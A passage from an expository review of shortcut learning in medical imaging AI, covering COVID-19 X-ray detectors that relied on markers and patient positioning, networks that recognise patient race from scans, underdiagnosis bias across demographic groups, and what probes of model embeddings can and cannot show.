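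Maguolo and Nanni instead trained networks to detect COVID-19 and took the negative test images from a dataset left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, and was lowest when the omitted dataset was a collection of children's X-rays. The networks labelled nearly everything as COVID-19, probably because they had learned to recognise the negative datasets and treated any unfamiliar image as positive.

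The best-known investigation is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They assembled two datasets from four public collections. Dataset I was modelled on the datasets used to build the published detectors. Dataset II was meant to be less confounded, because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain and were published by the same research team.

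| Dataset | Diagnosis | Collection | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Positive | GitHub repository | 408 | 262 |
| I | Negative | CXR14, from one US hospital | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| II | Positive | BIMCV-COVID-19+, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 1,596 | 1,015 |
| II | Negative | PadChest, from one hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 63,939 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the confounding in Dataset I as close to the worst case. The source and the diagnosis divide the images in exactly the same way, so a model that could not distinguish the sources could not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones either. This rules out a popular group of remedies that train a model to ignore differences between data sources.

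### Performance at new hospitals

Developers of COVID-19 detectors usually published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave's team therefore trained its own models, mainly a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs. The team kept the version with the highest AUC on validation images from the same sources as the training images.

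Models trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. (A perfect model that lost half its advantage over guessing would fall from an AUC of 1.0 to 0.75.) Models trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from Dataset II and poorly on Dataset I. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to produce fewer shortcuts because its images came from a single region, but this was not enough to make the images comparable. The PadChest images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

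Other researchers found similar drops. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained a COVID-19 model on a public dataset. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on that dataset to 0.64 at their own hospitals in Toronto. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three published designs, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVID-Net. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on a commonly used public test set, but did clearly worse on external images and on data from a hospital.

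A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that a large network can learn accidental patterns that a simpler model would miss. They tried two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) on 1,024 features from a network trained only on photographs. Neither reduced the drop. The original model also predicted 14 findings besides COVID-19, and simplifying that scheme did not help either.

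Another possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Images that doctors choose for scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the positive labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The gap remained when the team relabelled Dataset II so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

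These checks make a shortcut the most likely explanation for much of the drop, but they do not rule out every alternative. For example, even among patients with visible disease, those whose images appeared in published figures may have had more severe cases. Stronger evidence came from examining what the models responded to.

### From attribution maps to edited images

DeGrave and colleagues began with attribution maps, using a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the X-ray with a reference image, in this case a COVID-19-negative image from the training data, and gradually blends one into the other. For each pixel it calculates

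(pixel value in the X-ray − pixel value in the reference) × (change in the model's output per unit change in that pixel),

and averages the result over many blends and many reference images. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the model is sensitive to that difference.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the models may have learned something about the disease. But the maps often highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the GitHub images. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. In *The pitfalls of using open data*, a clinical review of 500 maps made by a different method found a similar emphasis on bones and soft tissue.

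An attribution map shows where in an image a model is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. Such maps can also be wrong, a problem later researchers tested for by planting shortcuts. The team therefore used *generative adversarial networks* to find out how the positive and negative images differed. One network altered negative X-rays to look positive, another did the reverse, and two more were trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. The first two were also penalised when an image converted to the other class and back differed from the original, which discouraged changes unrelated to the difference between the two groups.

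The generative networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the datasets differed, but not whether the COVID-19 detectors used those differences, because the generative networks learned them without the detectors. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the altered images to the detectors, the detectors reliably changed their answers, so they must have used some of the altered features. However, each image contained changes to both the lungs and the irrelevant details, so this test could not separate their effects.

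#### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

In the next experiment, the team swapped the left or right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and changed nothing else. They measured the effect in log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 2.7.

- In the negative image, the marker from the positive image raised the log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. A change of that size would take a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%.
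- In the positive image, the marker from the negative image lowered the log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-value was (r + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random patches with a larger effect than the marker. It was 0.001 for the positive image, so no random patch had a larger effect, and 0.005 for the negative image, so four did.

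They tested the patient's position in a similar way. Shoulders tended to reach the top of the frame in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

This is direct evidence that the models used the markers and the position of the shoulders, because the edits did not touch the signs of disease in the lungs. The control is imperfect because most random patches contain ordinary tissue, so they do not show whether another bright object would have had the same effect as a marker. But the two markers shifted the models' output in opposite directions, which suggests that their style mattered and not just their presence. The figures are also for individual images, so they do not show how much of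 the models' overall accuracy depended on these cues. Later researchers made such edits on a larger scale with image generators that follow written instructions.

DeGrave thought the detectors were rarely or never used clinically, according to a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked. Several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

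### Why an external test can pass a flawed model

Testing a model at a new hospital does not reveal its reliance on a cue that works the same way there, and DeGrave and colleagues argue that COVID-19 detectors can benefit from such cues. For instance, if men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a model that uses the patient's sex will keep some of its accuracy at the second one. Zech and colleagues had warned that a pneumonia model that recognised portable X-ray images might also perform well at a new hospital and still be of little use to a doctor.

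A shortcut can raise a model's score on images from a new hospital only if the model uses it, it is recognisable in those images, and it is correlated with the disease there in the same direction as in the training data. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the body from front to back or from back to front). These networks still worked well on external images, so both cues are recognisable at a new hospital. This does not show that the COVID-19 detectors used the cues, or that the cues were correlated with the disease in both places.

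Sex is probably also a weak cue. Suppose 60% of infected patients and 45% of uninfected patients are men (invented figures). A rule that ranks men above women would then have an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.575. Projection could matter more, because staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand.

The shortcut with the best evidence is the patient's position. The shoulder experiment showed that a detector used it, and average images from the four collections showed that position differed between positive and negative patients in a similar way in both datasets. Some of the detectors' remaining accuracy on external images therefore probably came from this shortcut.

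DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and that shared shortcuts must account for some of the rest. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop. They also did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts, so most of it might have come from signs of the disease.

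#### Cues that did not carry over

Other studies suggest that some common shortcuts rarely work on external data. Ong Ly and colleagues randomly rearranged the pixels within each X-ray, which destroyed the anatomy but preserved the overall mix of light and dark. A model trained on these scrambled images still detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.80 on the public dataset, but its AUC fell to 0.53 on scrambled images from Toronto.

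They used this result to estimate external performance without any external data:

estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5.

For COVID-19 this gives about 0.69, much closer to the actual 0.64 than the internal score of 0.99 was. The method was less accurate for heart recordings, predicting 0.52 when the model scored 0.70. Scrambling also removes the position of the shoulders and the shape of any marker, so the experiment does not test the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues thought most likely to carry over.

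In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) looked for two cues, contrast and sharpness. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. None of the images showed disease, so the network could learn only the alteration. When they applied these networks to COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, sharpness alone separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast with an AUC of 0.81. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

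They then compared a COVID-19 detector trained on COVIDx with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative Henry Ford patients came from the same hospitals over the same period.

| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

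The COVIDx model would have looked better in an output audit, but the Henry Ford model did much better in the external tests. Collecting both groups of patients from the same place appears to have removed most of the shortcuts that fail at new hospitals. It would not remove cues that accompany the disease everywhere, such as the use of portable machines for sicker patients. A detector that relied partly on such cues could produce the same steady scores. Zhang and colleagues checked the Henry Ford images only for differences in contrast and sharpness.

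## Models that recognise a patient's race in medical images

Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. trained separate networks to find out whether an X-ray reveals the hospital or the patient's sex. Gichoya, Banerjee et al. did the same for race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) and found that networks could identify it in several kinds of medical image, often with very high accuracy. Radiologists knew of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray or scan, and many assumed, mostly without saying so, that recognising it was almost impossible. The study did not measure how well radiologists do at the task.

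These networks learned to recognise race because the researchers trained them to. Their success shows that the images contain information about race and that a standard network can extract it, but not that a model trained to diagnose disease also extracts it or that race affects its diagnoses.

### Datasets and accuracy

Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race as the label. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. They consider self-reported race a good label for studying discrimination because biased decisions depend on how people identify and perceive one another, and doctors almost never know a patient's genetic ancestry.

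The study covered Asian, Black and White patients. It left out Hispanic patients, whose identity the hospitals had recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients. For images other than chest X-rays, the networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White ones.

| Image | Training dataset (patients in whole dataset) | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
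|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR (53,073), CheXpert (65,400) or Emory (90,518) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | National Lung Screening Trial (512) | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | Emory (27,160) | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Neck X-ray | Emory (997) | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | Digital Hand Atlas (691) | 0.87 | Not tested |

The paper's summary table gives 0.91 for hands. Each chest X-ray figure compares one racial group with the other two. A CT scan consists of many cross-sections, and the CT figures come from averaging the network's predictions over all of them. The AUC was lower for single cross-sections, at 0.92 on the original dataset and 0.80 and 0.83 on the other two.

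Unlike the COVID-19 detectors, the chest X-ray networks lost little accuracy at new hospitals, so whatever they responded to was not peculiar to one hospital. However, the chest X-rays and CT scans in the external tests all came from the United States, so the models may have been responding to a practice common to American hospitals.

### Body weight, disease and bone

Racial groups differ in their rates of some diseases and in average body weight, breast density and bone density, so a network might have been recognising one of these differences. To test this, the researchers gave simple models the suspected cue without the image and measured how well it predicted race.

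| Information given to the model | Dataset | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease labels and body-mass index together | Emory chest X-rays | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these comes close to the AUCs from images. Networks still recognised race among patients of similar body-mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, and in X-rays labelled as showing no disease, with AUCs of 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients.

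One result in the paper's summary table fits less well: a network trained on MIMIC-CXR images with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. The main text does not discuss this result. Balancing the groups probably meant discarding many images, so a smaller training set might explain the drop, but disease may also contribute more to the network's predictions than the other tests suggest.

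The tests also share a weakness because they rely on recorded values, which can be poor summaries of what an image shows. Body-mass index combines height and weight but does not measure where a person carries fat or muscle, both of which affect an X-ray. The disease labels record only whether each of 14 findings is present. The results therefore rule out the factors as recorded in the datasets, but not every physical difference related to them.

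*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, explains why the team also compared age groups. If the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of discrimination on health, they should have recognised race more easily in older patients. They did not, and the patient's sex made no appreciable difference either.

To test whether the models relied on bone density, Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, so that dense bone no longer stood out. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. They acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

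### Image regions and resolution

The researchers then altered the X-rays. In some experiments they trained a new network on the altered images, which tests whether what remains of the image is enough to identify race. In others they gave the altered images to a network trained on intact ones. This comes closer to testing what that network uses, but the network's accuracy may fall simply because the images are unfamiliar.

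All results below are for MIMIC-CXR. The first five rows come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the rest come from the published paper. On intact images, the type of network used in most of these experiments had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94.

| Alteration | New network trained? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the image removed | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
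| Image reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Lungs removed | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs removed | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by attribution maps covered | No | At least 0.67 |

Removing any one of nine squares from the image made almost no difference, which rules out a marker in the corner as the main explanation. According to the published paper, a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. The figures in the earlier version support this only for the top row, where each square alone gave 0.87 or 0.88. The squares in the middle row gave 0.81 to 0.82, and the one at the bottom centre gave only 0.60. The information is therefore spread widely but unevenly, and there appears to be more of it outside the lungs than inside.

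Radiologists on the team looked through attribution maps for every type of image but found no consistent pattern that would locate the information the models used to recognise race. Reducing the resolution did not isolate this information either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and the models still did better than guessing when images were reduced to a grid of 16 grey squares.

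### Filtering out coarse or fine detail

The most surprising results came from filtering the images by frequency. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves, which repeat only a few times across the image, represent broad shapes and shading, such as the outline of the chest. High-frequency waves, which repeat many times, represent edges, fine texture and noise.

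The researchers arranged the waves on a plane, with the lowest frequencies in the centre, and drew a circle of diameter d around the centre. A wave lies inside the circle if it repeats fewer than d/2 times across the image.

- A *low-pass filter* deletes every wave outside the circle, leaving a blurred image.
- A *high-pass filter* deletes every wave inside it, leaving only fine detail.

They then converted the remaining waves back into an image and trained a new network on the results.

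With the low-pass filter, the networks did well until d fell to about 10. At that point the image was very blurred and contained only patterns that repeated up to five times across its width. The networks' success on blurred images is not especially surprising, since a blurred X-ray still shows a person's build.

With the high-pass filter, the networks did well even when d was 100, which removes every pattern that repeats fewer than 50 times. The filtered images looked almost empty, and the radiologists on the team could not identify any anatomy in them or even tell that they were X-rays. The radiologists would have expected the networks to fail on these images if race were visible in the size or shape of some part of the body.

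However, a high-pass filtered image that looks empty to a person may still contain the positions of edges. The filter removes most of the contrast, but differences too faint to see can remain, and a network can learn to amplify them. The result therefore doesn't prove that the networks used something unrelated to anatomy.

Banerjee and colleagues also kept only narrow bands of frequencies in the images. In distinguishing White patients from the rest, a band of coarse detail (d from 10 to 25) gave an AUC of 0.86 and a band of much finer detail (d from 100 to 125) gave 0.84, compared with 0.91 when they kept most of the spectrum. Deleting everything between 10 and 150 still left an AUC of 0.82. These results show that the information is redundant, so a network deprived of one source can learn to use another. They do not show which frequencies the original network used, because each figure comes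 from a new network.

This redundancy makes it hard to prevent bias by removing race from the images. Gichoya and colleagues could make race hard to recognise only by degrading the X-rays so badly that they would probably have been useless for diagnosis. They concluded that "colorblind" models might be impossible in medical imaging, and recommended testing models for racial bias and designing them to produce equal outcomes.

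### Studies that found less information about race

Jabbour and colleagues (2020), whom Gichoya and colleagues cite, found race harder to recognise. They obtained an AUC of 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution. The 95% confidence interval was 0.54 to 0.79, so even its upper end was well below 0.91.

Jabbour and colleagues trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on the new images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that mismatched labels between the datasets may have lowered the result, but they could not check because they had no access to the new images. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Jabbour's network could use only what its fixed early layers already represented, whereas Gichoya's team let the whole network learn to recognise race. The small number of images would also have made the task harder.

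Gichoya and colleagues mention another negative result, from Pierson and colleagues. Their model for judging the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify patients' race. Because it was trained to assess arthritis, the result does not show whether a network trained to identify race could do so from knee X-rays.

### Where the information comes from

Gichoya and colleagues thought that differences in how hospitals take X-rays were unlikely to explain their results. The networks had recognised race in images from new hospitals, and also when all the images came from a single hospital or one type of machine. The researchers also noted that within each dataset, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, all the patients had been X-rayed at the same place, where staff presumably followed the same procedures for everyone. The assumption that procedures were the same for everyone has since been questioned.

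#### Shades of grey

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed all structure from 298,827 chest X-rays by recording only the percentage of each image's pixels that had each shade of grey. From these percentages alone, the best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. Ong Ly and colleagues had used a similar approach on COVID-19 X-rays, scrambling the pixels to keep only the mix of light and dark.

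That figure is probably too high, for the same reason as the pooled pneumonia results of Zech and colleagues. The images came from MIMIC-CXR and three other institutions. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images were of Black patients, compared with about 40% of the rest, so a model could guess race better by recognising where an image came from. The best AUC was 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other institutions together, but 0.77 on all the images combined. Burns and colleagues attribute the higher combined score to the larger amount of training data, which may also have helped. Within individual datasets, the best models scored between 0.58 and 0.73. Shades of grey therefore contain some information about race, but far less than the whole image.

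The team also trained networks on whole images from a single model of X-ray machine. These networks recognised race with an AUC of 0.99, and holding the voltage and exposure within fixed limits made no difference. A network can therefore recognise race without differences between machines or exposure settings, although it might still use them when available.

#### How staff take the X-ray

Other researchers have found that the way staff take the image plays a larger role. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter (2024) as finding that technical factors such as view position contribute substantially to the recognition of race. View position, also called projection, is either front to back or back to front, and often depends on how ill the patient is. If hospitals use one view more often for Black patients, the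 view carries information about race even without any difference in anatomy.

A single factor of this kind cannot explain the whole result, though. By the same calculation as for patient sex in the COVID-19 example, view position alone would give an AUC of 0.97 only if hospitals used one view for, say, 97% of one racial group and 3% of the other. View position can therefore contribute substantially while much of the accuracy comes from other cues, including other technical factors.

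Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *RadDiff* and conclude that models distinguish racial groups by how hospitals acquire the images, not by anatomy. Their tool uses language and image models to propose differences between two sets of X-rays in words, then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. Its top-ranked proposal scored 47% on a benchmark of 57 known differences. It is also likely to miss differences that radiologists have no words for, and finding a difference between two sets does not show that a race classifier relies on it. The conclusion that models don't use anatomy is therefore much less secure than the evidence that acquisition plays some part.

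#### Fat and artefacts in heart scans

Heart MRI scans suggest that models can also recognise race from parts of the body outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched by age and sex, from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A network identified race with 95.9% accuracy from the full images and 91.3% when the researchers blurred the heart. When they cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

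Attribution maps highlighted the heart most strongly in only 6% of the test images. They highlighted other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% and artefacts in 50%. Some artefacts are faint repeated echoes of the skin and fat, so these categories do not fully separate the body from the imaging process.

The heart region may contain more information about race than the cropped images suggest. Another network reached 74.2% accuracy from outlines of the heart chambers alone. The difference might arise because the outlines preserved the heart's position in the frame, which cropping would mostly have removed. The Black participants had a higher average body-mass index (28.6 against 26.9), so some of the information in the fat may reflect weight.

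Tight cropping reduced race recognition much more here than it has in chest X-rays. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, a probe of their disease model recognised race as well as before on MIMIC-CXR and only slightly less well on CheXpert. Nobody has yet identified a single source of the racial information in chest X-rays. The evidence fits a mixture of bodily and technical cues better than either alone.

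### Other attributes

Networks can also predict personal attributes other than race from medical images. Networks trained by Burns and colleagues identified sex in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.99 and age group with about 73% accuracy. They also distinguished emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients with about 83% accuracy, but a measure that gives each category equal weight was only about 0.63, so they were probably much worse at recognising the rarer categories. They could not reliably identify patients' body-mass index category. Gichoya and colleagues list earlier studies in which models predicted age, sex, high blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina, and distinguished American from Chinese patients in chest X-rays.

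### Why an output audit cannot reveal this

An output audit of a pneumonia detector compares the detector's answers with the correct diagnoses, and neither contains the patient's race. Suppose two detectors give the same probability of pneumonia for every patient, but a probe can read race from the embeddings of only one. Their accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC are identical, both overall and within each racial group, so no audit of their answers alone could tell them apart. Banerjee and colleagues had to train a probe on a disease model's embeddings to find that the model encoded race. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

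An ordinary audit could miss a detector's use of race, even though it would affect the detector's answers. Subgroup analysis might show that the detector was less accurate for one group, but such a gap can have other causes. The analysis also requires records of race, which were missing for 15% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28% in CheXpert. Testing the detector on images from another hospital might not help, because networks can recognise race in those too. Auditors also have no obvious way to erase race from an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes, as they could with a printed mark.

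Gichoya and colleagues point out that radiologists usually have no record of the patient's race and cannot see it in the image. A radiologist who checked a detector's answers one by one therefore also could not tell if its mistakes fell mainly on patients of one race.

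## Whether diagnostic models use the race they encode

A diagnostic model may encode race without using it, and a gap in error rates between racial groups can have other causes. Yet according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, much research on fairness in medical AI has assumed that models encode race, use it, and therefore treat racial groups unequally. Two earlier results suggested this. Banerjee and colleagues showed that a probe could read race from a disease model. A few months later, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, reported that such models missed disease more often in Black patients and several other groups.

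### Patients wrongly classified as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, CXR14 and a combination of all three, which contained 707,626 images. The networks predicted a set of diseases and a further label, "no finding", for images that showed none of them. The team defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as

P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is in the group and has a finding).

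This is the false-positive rate for the "no finding" label. The team used the same decision threshold for every patient.

Of the datasets in the study, only MIMIC-CXR recorded race. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black, Hispanic and female patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In CXR14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, possibly because some of the groups were small.

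Groups with more false "no finding" results had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found the same trade-off in a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%.

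#### Problems with the labels and the comparison

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that these gaps could not show whether the models were biased, because the groups differed in age and in how common disease was. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of White women and 21% of Black women under 40. A single threshold would be expected to produce different error rates in such groups.

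Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, but doctors missed the disease in 100 of them, so the dataset labels 600 patients as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes matches every label and appears perfect, while a model that identifies exactly the 500 ill patients appears to raise false alarms for 100 of the 600 "healthy" ones, or 17%. A random split puts the same kind of wrong labels into the training and test sets, so the worse model can score higher on the test.

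Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the test could not distinguish a biased model from biased data, but they did not claim that the models were fair.

#### Resampling the test set

The same group then tried to correct for the differences it could measure. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. They then resampled the test sets, repeating some images, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and in how common each disease was.

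| Test | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert: false-positive rate | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR: false-positive rate | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert: sensitivity | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR: sensitivity | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed nearly all of the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding", which suggests that the composition of the groups had caused it. It had almost no effect on the gap for pleural effusion, and the models still missed more effusions in Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen write that such disparities tend to disappear after controlling for confounding factors, but the effusion gap remained.

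Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset. The false-positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients was again 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, although the two training sets differed in their proportions of Black patients and rates of disease. This also suggests that the test data is the cause, but two models that had learned to use race in the same way could produce the same result.

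#### Error rates at a shared threshold

A model can have different error rates in two groups even if it separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both. Suppose the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve and the threshold wrongly flags 20% of them. If every score in one group is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 26% of that group's healthy patients and catches more of its ill ones. The AUC within the group does not change, because the scores of ill and healthy patients rise by the same amount.

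This appears to be the usual pattern. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, trained 117 classifiers for 13 chest X-ray findings on embeddings from nine public encoders. Within each of two hospitals, they found no statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups for any classifier. But false-positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 at the other, by a median of 6.

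The pattern also held for an untrained encoder with random weights, so such a gap can appear even when the encoder has not learned about race. The model could still use race, because even a random encoder passes on some racial information and the classifier on top of it was trained.

### What a successful probe shows

Gichoya and colleagues had used a probe to argue that disease models were at risk of using race. Glocker and colleagues examined what such a test can establish. It has four steps:

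1. Train a network to detect disease, then freeze all its weights.
2. Replace the final layer with a new one that predicts race.
3. Train only the new layer, using images of patients whose race is known.
4. Measure how well it predicts race for other patients.

The new layer has its own weights, which may have nothing to do with those of the layer it replaced. Glocker and colleagues illustrated the problem with a model that classifies objects by colour. The embedding contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a probe tests whether it also reveals shape. There are three scenarios:

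- *Scenario A:* Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A colour model needs only x₁, so a probe for shape fails.
- *Scenario B:* Both depend on x₁ and x₂, but in different ways. For instance, colour might depend on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂. A probe for shape succeeds perfectly, but shape has no bearing on the colour model's answer.
- *Scenario C:* Colour and shape are correlated and depend on much the same combination of x₁ and x₂. A probe for shape succeeds, and the colour model may be using shape.

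A successful probe shows that a model encodes race, but however accurate the probe is, it cannot show whether the model uses race to make diagnoses. In medical imaging, the encoding would be a concern for the model's present diagnoses only if the model uses it.

Glocker and colleagues then trained probes for race on four encoders with the same architecture. Two were trained to detect disease, one on all the patients and one on White patients only. The third was trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the fourth had random weights. The table gives the results on CheXpert, with each racial group compared with the other two.

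| Encoder | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to recognise race in one. Yet a probe predicted race from its features as accurately as from those of the disease models. Probes for sex gave similar results, with AUCs above 0.90 for all the encoders except the random one.

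From this and later work, Sutariya and Petersen conclude that models trained for a single disease learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. They add that the embeddings of a chest X-ray foundation model differed more by race. The comparison with photographs shows that training on disease labels added little racial information, but it does not rule out that the final layer uses the racial information that was there anyway.

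#### Other detectors of encoded attributes

Probes are one of many methods for finding sensitive attributes in embeddings. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 such methods in *ShortKit-ML*. Their software checks whether embeddings contain information about an attribute beyond what the correct diagnosis would reveal. It labels this extra information a shortcut, but the test detects encoding, and Cajas and colleagues caution that a detection does not prove that a model relies on the attribute.

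The first tests of the detectors used artificial embeddings. In the null datasets, the groups did not differ, so any detection was a false alarm. Three detectors raised an alarm on every null dataset. One looked for a direction in the embedding that separated the groups, one for small sets of inputs that were enough to identify the attribute, and one for differences in how often each group received a positive prediction. Two more raised false alarms on every null dataset when the embeddings were longer, one at 256 numbers or more and the other at 512.

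The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 detectors that could run on this data had to agree. But this rule also missed real differences of 0.2 standard deviations and detected only those of 0.5 or more.

On real chest X-rays, five of the 13 detectors flagged race in every MIMIC-CXR encoder, and six or seven did in every CheXpert encoder. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. For three of the four MIMIC-CXR encoders, three of the five detections came from the detectors that always give a positive result. A fourth came from the detector that failed on 512-dimensional null embeddings, and at least one of these encoders, RAD-DINO, produces 768-dimensional embeddings. The fifth came from a clustering method.

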